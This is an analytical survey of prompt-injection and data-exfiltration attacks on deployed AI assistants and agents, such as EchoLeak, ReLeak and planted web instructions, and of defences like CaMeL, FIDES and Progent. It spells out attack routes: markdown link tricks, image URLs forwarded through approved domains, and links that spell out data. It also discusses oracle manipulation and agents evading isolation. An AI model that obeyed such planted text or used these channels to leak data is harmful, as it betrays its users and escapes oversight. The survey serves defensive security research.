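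A thief doesn't need an exact copy of a model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites research showing that someone who queries a model for long enough can recover approximate weights or details of its design. It adds that training a new model on the answers may reproduce some of the original's abilities, although refusals might prevent the dangerous ones from being copied. A limit on total traffic can't stop either method, because ordinary customers receive the same kind of answers all day. The company would have to detect the attempt and restrict that user.

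### Why one bit can be enough

Limiting the number of bits a model can output limits how many different messages it can choose between, but not how much damage a message can do, which depends on how the receiver acts on it. If a bank lets a model approve or reject a transfer of a million euros, a one-bit answer decides whether the money moves. If a company asks a model whether a new program is safe to install, a wrong "yes" can put millions of hostile instructions on the company's computers, even though those instructions arrived by another route.

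A short list of messages makes the damage easier to work out in advance. If software responds to each message in a fixed way, the shop can go through all 505 combinations of category and refund and find the worst result of each. It then has to multiply these results by the number of cases in a day, since a thousand small refunds can cost more than one large one. The shop can't check the notes this way, because there are about 10³⁹⁵ possible notes of 200 keyboard characters, and they are read by a person, whose response depends on the wording and on whatever else they have been told.

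### Oracles that only answer questions

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worry that an AI far more intelligent than people could direct the future according to flawed goals. They examine an Oracle AI, which does nothing in the world except answer questions. They conclude that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

An AI that can only answer questions, called an oracle, can still influence events because people act on its answers. Suppose a furniture shop asks an oracle how many lamps it will sell next month and rewards it for accuracy. If the oracle says "none", the shop orders no lamps and sells none, so the oracle gets a perfect score for a forecast that came true only because the shop believed it. A very capable oracle might also persuade its users to give it more control, which would let it collect more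 reward.

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, propose two designs meant to prevent this even under pessimistic assumptions about the oracle's motives. Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Now and then, at random, software hides the answer from everyone, waits for the true outcome and scores the hidden answer against it. The rest of the time people read the answer and the oracle gets nothing. If software hides a share ε of the answers, the expected reward for an answer a is

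ε × S(a) + (1 − ε) × 0,

where S(a) is the score that a can expect in a world where nobody reads it. Manipulating the readers can't raise this number. In a month when the shop doesn't see the forecast, it orders lamps as usual and sells perhaps 200, so "none" would score badly. The oracle does best by answering "200" every time.

This works only if each answer's reward is separate from all the others. Otherwise the oracle could use the answers people read to improve its later scores. The correct answer also has to become known without anyone reading the oracle's answer, in a form that software can use for scoring. Predictions of sales and prices can meet this condition, but a design for a new lamp can't, because somebody has to read and build it before anyone knows whether it is good.

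The forecast also describes a world in which nobody saw it, which is an advantage for warnings. Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false because somebody acted on them. For other questions, the forecast may be wrong once the shop responds to it. Hiding answers also means that the shop sometimes gets no forecast when it needs one. Holtman's version hides answers only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning, so real users can see every answer. The designers then have to build that imagined world correctly.

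A more basic weakness of the counterfactual oracle is that it doesn't narrow the output channel. The design removes a reason for the AI to send a manipulative answer, but the AI can still send one. It would still have a reason to if training had given it a goal other than the reward, or if it were following text planted by an attacker.

Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, has to choose from a short list of permitted answers, so a single answer has no room for a persuasive argument. The shop could ask which of eight glues will hold a lamp's base the longest. The answer carries three bits, and the shop can test the glue before using it.

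Many short answers can add up to a long message. A thousand three-bit answers carry 3,000 bits, enough for about 450 characters of arbitrary text. Here too, the oracle must have no goal beyond the current question. If people can't check one oracle's answer until they have another's, the two oracles might each deliver part of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore recommend choosing questions that can be split into small parts and checking each answer before asking for the next.

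Checks on an oracle's answer have to cover whatever could go wrong. An oracle that picks one of eight listed glues outputs only three bits, but those are enough to choose a glue that gives off poisonous fumes. A strength test won't detect the fumes. People also have to write the list themselves, so the oracle can't suggest a glue nobody had thought of.

### What ten answers are worth

Experiments can partly determine how useful a model remains behind such a narrow channel. Rinberg and colleagues tested a design in which a strong model can only answer yes or no, while a weaker one writes the text that users see. A company could then strictly limit the strong model's output. The weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted a problem, asked the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, and then revised it.

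Some of the improvement could come from Haiku checking its own work, so the researchers also had Haiku answer its own questions. The table covers only the problems that Haiku failed at first and Opus could solve, and it gives the share that Haiku got right after the ten answers.

| Benchmark | Haiku answers | Opus answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| MATH, geometry | 28.1% | 37.3% |
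| MBPP, short programs | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 6.5% | 7.9% |
| AIME, competition maths | 10.8% | 6.9% |

Most of the benefit came from the checking. In 31% of the successful corrections, Opus had answered "yes" to every question. When the method failed, Haiku had often confirmed each step of an approach that was wrong from the start, or asked about unimportant details such as code style. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small, inconsistent gains. The researchers tested only maths, science and programming problems with verifiable answers, so the results may not carry over to advice or ordinary writing.

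On some benchmarks, the share rose when Opus wrote the questions as well as the answers, reaching 51.5% on the programs and 13.1% on the expert questions. But Haiku then received more than ten bits, because a question such as "Did you forget the negative numbers?" itself contains a lot of information.

A small model that can't work out the first five decimal places of √17 alone can find them with 17 yes-or-no questions, if it thinks to ask ones like "Is the number formed by those digits above 49,999?" There are 100,000 possibilities, and each answer rules out about half of those left. This contradicts Rinberg and colleagues' suggestion that no series of yes-or-no questions would help such a model.

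The AIME results show the same gap between what a channel can carry and what honest users get out of it. Every answer in that competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so two parties with an agreed code could pass on any of them in ten bits. The researchers had given Opus the correct answers for reference. Yet after ten one-bit replies, Haiku got only 19% of the problems it had first failed right, counting those that Opus couldn't solve alone. A company that narrows a channel to stop a leak may therefore lose most of the channel's usefulness long before the channel is too small to carry a secret.

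## How data has left deployed assistants

Limiting what an output can carry helps only if someone has identified that output. In many of the leaks researchers have found in commercial assistants, the data left through a route the designers had overlooked, such as the URL of an image.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker plants an instruction in the content, the model collects the data, and the data leaves by any available route. This kind of theft needs all three, so the furniture shop can prevent it by removing any one of them from its support agent.

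The shop could cut off the agent's access to private data by disconnecting the record lookup. The agent would then answer from the shop's published policies and the customer's own email, so an attacker couldn't use it to steal other people's records. But the attacker could still persuade the agent to issue a refund or send fraudulent messages to other people from the shop's address.

The shop could remove the untrusted content by having its staff read the email and type requests to the agent. The lookup tool would also have to leave out delivery notes, because customers write those. An outsider could then no longer plant an instruction. But a misaligned model could still send data out, and a well-behaved one could still send a reply to the wrong customer.

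It is hard to remove every way for data to leave. Staff could check and send every reply, but an employee in a hurry may not notice a stranger's address in a draft. The agent would also have to stop deciding refunds, since even the amount of a refund can encode a few bits of data. With both measures in place, an attacker could still use a draft to mislead the employee who reads it, perhaps into paying a refund by hand.

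The trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker who wants money doesn't need private data if the assistant reads untrusted text and can make payments.

Tools that each look safe alone can also complete the trifecta when combined. Willison worries especially about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, because it encourages people to combine tools from different makers, none of whom can protect users from the combination.

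Willison lists 14 leaks that researchers reported between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app for iPhones. The makers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took. These fixes don't make the model harder to manipulate, so an attacker who finds another route may still be able to extract data.

### EchoLeak

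Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats. When an employee asks something, software searches this material and adds the relevant parts to the model's input. Those parts can include an email from a stranger. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that an attacker could use such an email to get confidential data out of a company without anyone clicking on anything. They named the attack EchoLeak.

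The attacker had no access to Copilot, which only employees could use, and Microsoft had put several defences in place. The table draws on the discoverers' account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), and on the analysis in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025).

| Defence | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Block email that contains instructions for the model | The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
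| Link removal | Delete links to outside sites from Copilot's answers | The filter missed some of the ways to write a link |
| Browser restrictions | Load images only from approved domains | A service on an approved domain would fetch other addresses |
| Source references | Show the employee which documents Copilot used | The email asked the reader not to mention it, and Copilot complied |

The link filter failed because of a parser differential. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation for formatting text that offers several ways to write a link. The filter recognised only the most common one, but the chat window displayed the others too.

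Even after the attack bypassed the classifier and the link filter, the employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers had Copilot put an image in its answer. A browser requests an image as soon as it displays the page, and the image's address can contain a line from a confidential file. Whoever runs the server at that address can read the line in the server's logs, even if there is no image.

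The browser blocked this because the attacker's server wasn't on Microsoft's list of approved image domains. The researchers searched the approved domains for a service that would forward a request to another server. They found one in SharePoint that worked only if the employee first accepted an invitation, and another in Teams that required no action from the employee. The browser sent its request to Microsoft, as the rules allowed, and Microsoft's server forwarded it to the attacker.

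According to Ravia, the attack could take anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any email, files and Teams messages Copilot had retrieved. Reddy and Gujral call this a complete failure of Copilot's isolation, but Copilot still read only what the employee was allowed to read. As heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* points out, that can include sensitive material.

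Microsoft's entry in the public catalogue of flaws, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes EchoLeak as AI command injection and puts it in the general category of injection flaws. CISA's assessment in the same record rates the technical impact as total and lists no known exploitation. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Aim gave the severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.

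Microsoft finished the repair on its own servers in May 2025 and published its advisory on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, and as far as Ravia's team knows, no setting could have protected them earlier. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the overlooked type of link, along with embedded images, from outside content. The patches also reportedly added options to keep outside email out of Copilot's input in some situations. Those options remove the untrusted content from the trifecta, but Copilot then can't help with a question about an email from a client.

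Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. "Real-world" here means that it worked on a commercial product, since they report no victims. Willison lists many earlier leaks that were also real-world in that sense. Ravia makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the assistant at hostile material or could take only certain data.

### Routes the designers hadn't counted

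To display an image in a model's reply, the user's browser sends a request to an address the model wrote, and that request can send data out. Designers can easily miss this because the user only sees a picture arrive and the model has only written text.

A related mistake is to approve a domain only because its owner is trusted not to serve anything harmful. The designer also needs to know whether any service on that domain will forward a request, and the data in it, to somewhere else, and a large company's domain may host hundreds of services. Bing was on the list of approved image domains that Ravia published in 2025. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the same research team, now called Cato AI Labs, announced in December 2026. One of them put data in an image address and got it to the attacker through Bing, according to Nexo Causal's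 *ReLeak* (2026).

Ordinary tool calls can carry data out even when the tool's purpose is to read. GitHub's official MCP server, which connects models to the code-sharing site, combined all three parts of the trifecta. It could read public bug reports, which any stranger can write, and it could read private code. It could also publish what it had read by opening a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. Anyone can read a pull request in a public project, although developers think of it as a contribution.

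Anthropic treated page requests as an output. Claude's chat product can hold memories of a user's earlier conversations, and it has a tool for opening web pages, so an attacker might get the model to put those memories into an address. Anthropic let the tool open only exact addresses that the user had typed or the search tool had returned. But Willison reports in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, a running collection of blog posts, that the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with links for individual letters, and Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by choosing which links to follow.

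Each choice among 26 links can carry up to 4.7 bits, so a handful of requests is enough to send a name. The interface limited which messages could be sent, but the attacker had written the list of permitted messages. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, and it stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

Documents and memory can act as channels between sessions, because a later session of the model may read what an earlier one wrote. In July 2026, Willison described an attack by Håkon Måløy on Copilot for Word. Hidden instructions in a source document could make Copilot alter the document it was drafting and copy the instructions into it. Anyone who later used that draft as a source would pass them on. The attack spreads influence without needing to steal anything. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix before publication, but had no measure that covered every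 version of the attack.

An assistant's memory can connect conversations in the same way. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch, an attack on Microsoft Copilot that the security company Varonis published in August 2026. The attack combined malicious links with changes to the assistant's memory that remain after the user closes the chat.

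Companies have also sent out data in a form they believed nobody could read. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return a model's private reasoning to customers' software in encrypted blocks. Willison describes a paper in which researchers took a block from a strong model, gave it to a weaker model from the same company, and got the weaker model to write out its contents. This worked because all the models in a family used the same key. After the researchers reported the problem, they could no longer repeat the attack.

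Designers also overlook inward channels. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) covers four attacks that separate teams published within about ten days in July. In one, Manifold Security showed that any other browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Claude's extension waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks, but never checked whether the click came from a person. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking.

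In all these cases a person found the route. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, about 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. A designer who lists channels with outside attackers in mind can miss ones that a capable model finds by searching.

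### Closing one route at a time

Researchers kept finding new ways to get data out of Microsoft's Copilot assistants after EchoLeak. The table's January entry comes from Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), and its June 2026 entry comes from *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team.

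| Published | Attack | What the user had to do | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | EchoLeak | Ask Copilot a question | Anything in the model's context |
| January 2026 | Varonis's one-click attack | Click a link | Name, location and details from the chat history |
| June 2026 | SearchLeak | Click a link | Email, files and one-time login codes |
| August 2026 | CoSnitch | Open a malicious link | Sensitive data from Copilot |
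| December 2026 | ReLeak, three attacks | Ask Copilot a question | Confidential data from internal email |

The attacks that need a click are easier to resist in principle, but the SearchLeak link led to one of Microsoft's own domains. An employee trained to check where a link goes would have seen nothing wrong, and ThaiCERT warns that software that blocks dangerous links might also miss it. The January attack kept running after the user closed the chat.

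Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 35* (2026) reports a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 for CoSnitch. ReLeak is the closest to EchoLeak, because the hostile email can sit unread until the employee's question causes Copilot to retrieve it. The attackers' routes out were the image address, a link to a saved file, and code. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) adds that a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, failed to block outgoing traffic, contrary to its documentation.

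Microsoft closed the three ReLeak routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, before the researchers published. The researchers said that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*).

That judgement is fair to the overall design, since an outsider's email could still direct what Copilot did with internal data, but it may underrate the individual repairs. Five publications in 18 months don't show whether each new attack took more work than the last, and researchers may have been looking harder.

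### Attacks on live websites

The researchers in the table attacked real products to report the flaws, but criminals have also begun to plant instructions for AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on live websites. In both, the attackers pushed their sites up the search rankings and put instructions in parts of the page that people don't see.

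One site posed as the documentation for programming software. It instructed coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, paid to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to instruct agents to treat the fake site as the authoritative one.

Zscaler then tested its own agent on these sites in a sandbox, using 26 models. Four of them, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, made the fraudulent payment. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the fake DeBank site legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one, but no model did so when Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison.

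The planted text is therefore evidence of attacks in the wild, but the four payments were made in laboratory tests. The payment scam also works without the lethal trifecta, since an agent with no access to private data could still cost its owner $3. A designer who had blocked every route for stolen data might have left the payment tool unrestricted.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also building tools for such attacks. These tools would lower the skill an attacker needs, much as free scanning tools did for SQL injection.

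### Known losses

These cases have produced little evidence of actual losses. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected by EchoLeak, and Cato knows of none affected by ReLeak. Mascellino reports no payment to the website scammers outside Zscaler's tests.

The absence of known victims is only moderately reassuring, because a victim might never find out. In EchoLeak, the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image, and Copilot wouldn't have mentioned the email. Microsoft runs the service and can look for past attacks much more easily than its customers can, so outsiders largely have to take its word. The companies that publish the attacks have an interest in making them seem serious, since many of them sell protection. Ravia's account of EchoLeak, for example, recommends Aim's own guardrails.

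Some recent tests suggest that such attacks have become difficult. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant based on Claude Opus 4.6 and get it to reveal a secret. According to Willison, about 2,000 people took part, and all 6,000 or so attempts failed. Yet persistent attackers usually succeeded against the same model in Anthropic's graphical-interface test. The results may differ largely because Irarrázaval's assistant had explicit rules against revealing secrets or obeying commands in email, or because many of the people who wrote to it were presumably amateurs.

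Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its coding agent, Claude Code, in "auto mode", in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts across 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, and none succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Within weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. Rehberger got the agent to download and unpack an archive, then run harmless-looking code that loaded a malicious file from it. The agent never obeyed a planted instruction to do harm, so a test that checked only whether it obeyed such instructions would have missed the attack.

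## Limiting what a manipulated model can do

Rehberger's attack on Claude Code worked even though the agent never obeyed a planted order to do harm. A developer who can't rule out manipulation can still limit its effects. The furniture shop would assume that an attacker already controls its support agent, and use ordinary software to control which of the agent's lookups, refunds and replies take effect.

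This software has to check whether the agent is entitled to take an action, and on whose behalf, whereas a filter has to check whether a message is hostile. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential might let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there.

### The confused deputy

A customer can't look up a stranger's address, but the support agent can. If a customer talks the agent into doing it, the agent becomes a confused deputy.

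David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party." While handling an email from Lee, the support agent could therefore see only Lee's orders and do only what Lee could do on the shop's website. Lee can't approve a refund there, so the agent could only request one, and other software or a member of staff would have to decide whether to grant it.

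The idea is older than language models. In 1977 Kenneth Biba described a security model in which a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's trust level and can then no longer change anything above it.

The rule gets stricter as an agent reads text from more people. If Lee's order includes a delivery note that a neighbour typed, the agent should keep only the privileges that Lee and the neighbour share, which may be none. The restriction also has to last as long as the text stays in the model's context. The software has to identify who wrote each piece of text, which is difficult if anyone can forge the sender's address on an email.

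Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a checklist instead. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world

If a task needs all three properties, the agent shouldn't act on its own, and a person or another reliable check has to approve its actions. The rule builds on the lethal trifecta, but its last property includes changes such as payments, so it also covers an agent tricked into spending money. The furniture shop's agent has all three.

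One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that searches the web and has access to its user's private details. It needs the user's confirmation before it books or pays for anything, and it can open only web addresses that come from trusted sources, not ones it has composed. An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

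Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover spam, the agent's own mistakes or false statements in a reply. It also warns that a user may confirm a dangerous action without reading it. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) expected users to do this often, because people use an assistant to avoid tedious work and will learn to click "OK" as fast as they can.

### Two models and a program

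In the same post, Willison proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, the controller, passes messages between them. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the controller stores the summary under a name such as `$VAR2` and passes only the name to the privileged model. The privileged model can ask the controller to display `$VAR2` without seeing its contents.

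CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, develops this into a system that also checks where each value came from. Suppose that a customer has ordered an €80 lamp and a €300 sofa, and an employee of the furniture shop types: "Refund the item that the customer in case 812 says is broken, and email them to confirm." The privileged model sees only this request. It turns it into a short program, roughly like this:

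```
email = read_email(case=812)
order = look_up_order(case=812)
item = quarantined_model("Which item is broken?", email)
refund(order, item)
send_email(to=order.address, body="We have refunded your " + item)
```

CaMeL runs the program one line at a time in its own interpreter, which labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The email is labeled "untrusted". The order's price and address come from the shop's own records, so they count as trusted. When the quarantined model reads the email and outputs "lamp", the interpreter marks that output as untrusted too, because it depends on the email.

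Before each action, the interpreter checks a policy the shop wrote. The refund policy might require that the order come from the shop's records and include the item. The email policy might require a trusted address whose owner is allowed to read everything in the message.

Suppose the email contains an order to send the whole customer database to an outsider. The quarantined model may try to obey, but it has no tools, and the program has no step that reads the database. Separating the two models is enough to stop this attack.

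An attacker can still redirect a reply if the program takes the address from the email. Text in the email can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the controller then sends the message there. Debenedetti and colleagues found this flaw in Willison's original design. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that CaMeL fixes it with labels. The address inherits the email's "untrusted" label, so CaMeL blocks the message or requires the user's approval before sending it.

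But if the email says that the sofa is broken, the quarantined model returns "sofa". The sofa is on the order, so the policy allows the refund and the shop loses €300 instead of €80. The result is the same whether the customer lied or planted an instruction aimed at the model. The attack succeeds because it only replaces one permitted value with another.

The shop could require every detail of a refund to come from a trusted source, but then the agent could never act on a complaint. Unlike the surname in a parameterised query, a complaint is supposed to affect what the software does.

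### Labels and noninterference

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, which tracks data through a program and restricts where it can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main kinds of label. Confidentiality labels can list everyone who is allowed to read a value, and integrity labels can list everyone who might have written it.

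When a program combines two values, the result gets a label at least as strict as both. If Lee and the staff may read one record, and O'Brien and the staff may read another, only the staff may read a summary of both. The label also keeps every possible writer of either value. If Lee may have written one text and O'Brien the other, either of them may have influenced the summary.

The strongest guarantee that such labels can support is noninterference. Changing an input that an observer isn't allowed to see must not change anything that the observer does see. For two sets of inputs a and b, let a ≈ b mean that they look the same to the observer. A program P satisfies noninterference if, for all a and b:

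if a ≈ b, then P(a) ≈ P(b).

For example, if the shop changes only O'Brien's record, everything Lee receives must stay the same. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so for a model, the probabilities of everything Lee might receive must stay the same. The formula also applies to integrity. If only the untrusted text changes, every value labelled "trusted" must stay the same.

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It prevents an agent from copying a secret directly but not from leaking it through decisions. An agent that puts O'Brien's address in a reply to Lee violates both guarantees. An agent that sends Lee a discount only when O'Brien is in debt copies nothing, but Lee may still learn about the debt, so the agent violates only noninterference. Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy because, under noninterference,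 an agent that had read anything secret could hardly use any tool with visible effects.

CaMeL also tries to track decisions, but it misses some. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a program that should keep a bank balance secret. The program sets a flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if the balance is low. CaMeL marks the flag as secret when the program changes it. If the balance is high, the program skips that line, so the flag stays "yes" and still counts as public. A later step can then email an outsider if the flag is "yes", which reveals that the balance is not low.

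Whether CaMeL's policy blocks a program can depend on a secret, so each attempt can leak one bit. When a program fails, ordinary Python code outside the interpreter tries again, and nothing tracks the leaked information as it passes through this outer loop. An attacker who can make the loop repeat could extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

Garby and colleagues also found that the labelling mistakenly marked an untrusted value as trusted once it was inserted into a longer string. CaMeL's designers had already demonstrated two leaks in their system, including one through errors that an attacker triggers, and had discussed another through timing. They called a formal proof a "crucial direction" for future work.

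### A calculus for agent programs

Garby and colleagues give such a proof for LLMbda, a small programming language, or calculus, that they designed. It has built-in operations for prompting a model, copying or clearing a conversation, and running code that the model writes. Every value and every conversation has a label, and a program stops if it reaches an operation that its labels forbid.

The main theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. They all satisfy a version of noninterference that allows for one leak, which is whether the program finishes. Let d₁ and d₂ be the probabilities that the program fails to finish on two inputs that look the same to the observer. The difference between the two sets of visible results, measured by the same total variation distance as in Pant and colleagues' work, is at most

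(d₁ + d₂) / 2.

If the program fails to finish 2% of the time on one input and 4% on the other, the distance is at most 0.03. If it always finishes, the distance is zero.

Another theorem concerns endorsement, an explicit instruction to treat an untrusted value as trusted. An agent needs this to pay a bill whose amount it read in an email. Endorsement weakens the protection against untrusted text, but Garby and colleagues prove that it can't cause a secret to leak. They checked all the proofs by computer in Lean. They also proved that the interpreter that calls the model behaves as the theorems assume, which makes the kind of bug they found in CaMeL less likely.

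The theorems still depend on developers labeling every source of data correctly and putting a check on every sensitive tool. The calculus also treats all data sources as part of the program, which real inboxes and databases are not. The definition compares the final results of a program, so it doesn't cover an observer who measures how long the program takes.

This is consistent with the inseparability theorem, which applies only to defences inside a model. LLMbda restricts what a model's output can affect, however badly the model confuses instructions with data.

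### What each design enforces

Most agents don't run on a proved interpreter, and developers can choose from many simpler designs. The table compares the six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend with FIDES and with Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025).

| Design | What software enforces | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Which listed action it picks |
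| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | The content of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
| Dual model | The model with tools never reads untrusted text | The values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any untrusted data arrives | The values that the program handles |
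| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | The step that the message already triggered |
| FIDES | Each tool call must satisfy a policy on the labels of the call and its data | Details that the policy leaves open |
| Progent | Each tool call must match rules on the tool's name and inputs | Anything within the permitted calls |

The map-reduce pattern can keep the remaining damage small. Suppose the shop asks an agent to find this month's invoices in a folder and forward them to its accountant. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. Malicious instructions in a file can still get that file forwarded, but the attacker could have achieved that by writing a fake invoice.

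These designs work best when the agent can plan without looking at the data. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-independent. "Send my three latest emails to Slack" is one, because the steps are the same whatever the emails say. "If one of my emails asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar" is data-dependent, because what the agent should do depends on what the emails say.

FIDES allows some data-dependent tasks by limiting how much information the planning model receives. It hides untrusted results from the planning model, which can instead query a quarantined model about them. Constrained decoding can restrict the answer to "yes" or "no", or to a short list. FIDES then labels the answer with its type and origin. A policy might allow a yes-or-no answer, but not free text, to influence a calendar entry.

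A yes-or-no answer can't carry a planted instruction, so the planning model stays safe from takeover, but the answer can still be wrong. If the shop's agent asks whether the customer is reporting damage and "yes" leads to a refund, an attacker can get a refund by causing a false "yes".

Progent blocks every tool call that its rules don't permit, without tracking where data came from. A rule can be as specific as "send a Slack message, but only to Alice". Because the rules differ from task to task, Progent has a language model write the initial ones from the user's request, before it has read anything untrusted.

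The model can then propose changes to the rules as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, checks whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones didn't. If they would, the change needs approval; otherwise, Progent applies it automatically. Shi and colleagues prove that the set of permitted calls can't grow without approval. In their tests on AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks on which Nasr and colleagues beat the filters, only 6% of updates needed approval.

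The guarantee therefore depends on the quality of the approvals. Shi and colleagues let developers approve every expansion automatically, which removes the protection, or refuse them all, which blocks tasks that turn out to need another tool. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when they write such policies by hand, and that hostile text in a tool's result may lead the update mechanism to relax the rules.

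### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: banking, Slack, travel and a general office workspace. The table includes Debenedetti and colleagues' results for CaMeL, and Garby and colleagues' later comparison of CaMeL with and without its policy checks. The FIDES figures are averages across the four settings. The last row comes from *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

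| Defence and test | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, on o3, under attack | 84% | 77% | None that its designers meant it to stop |
| FIDES, on GPT-4o, no attack during the tasks | 84% | 50% | None |
| CaMeL's policy checks, on GPT-5.2, banking only, no attack during the tasks | 67% | 38% | None in 231 separate attacked runs |
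| Progent, on Qwen2.5-7B, three settings, under attack | 45% | 27% | 4.2% |

Without a defence, 152 attacks succeeded against the GPT-4o agent in the FIDES study. Shi and colleagues reported much better results for Progent on GPT-4o than those in the last row. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent stayed about as useful as before. They approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the low rate reflects how well the model wrote the rules more than the guarantee about approvals. The initial policy without updates cut attack success to 2.5%.

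The drop in task completion ranges from seven percentage points to more than thirty, partly because the tasks differ. Costa and colleagues count 5% of the workspace tasks as data-dependent, compared with 44% of the banking tasks. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which a strict policy forbids. Garby and colleagues cite another system, TypeGuard, that completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and eight with them. CaMeL completed seven under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers observed that many of these tasks need flows of data "that no secure policy would admit."

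How many tasks FIDES completes also depends on the model. It completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, which was better at handling hidden values. Both models are old, so current ones would probably fail fewer tasks because of poor planning, but no model can complete a task that the policy forbids.

These defences also use more computing power. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. On the small Qwen model, Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

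Garby and colleagues tried to recover the lost tasks with an agent called Randori, written in LLMbda. It practises on an artificial copy of the world, where it can fail and retry safely, then runs the finished program once for real. It may endorse untrusted values, but it must choose which ones before reading them. Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks on GPT-5.2 with all its checks running. On Qwen3.7-plus, it completed 75% with endorsement and 62.5% without.

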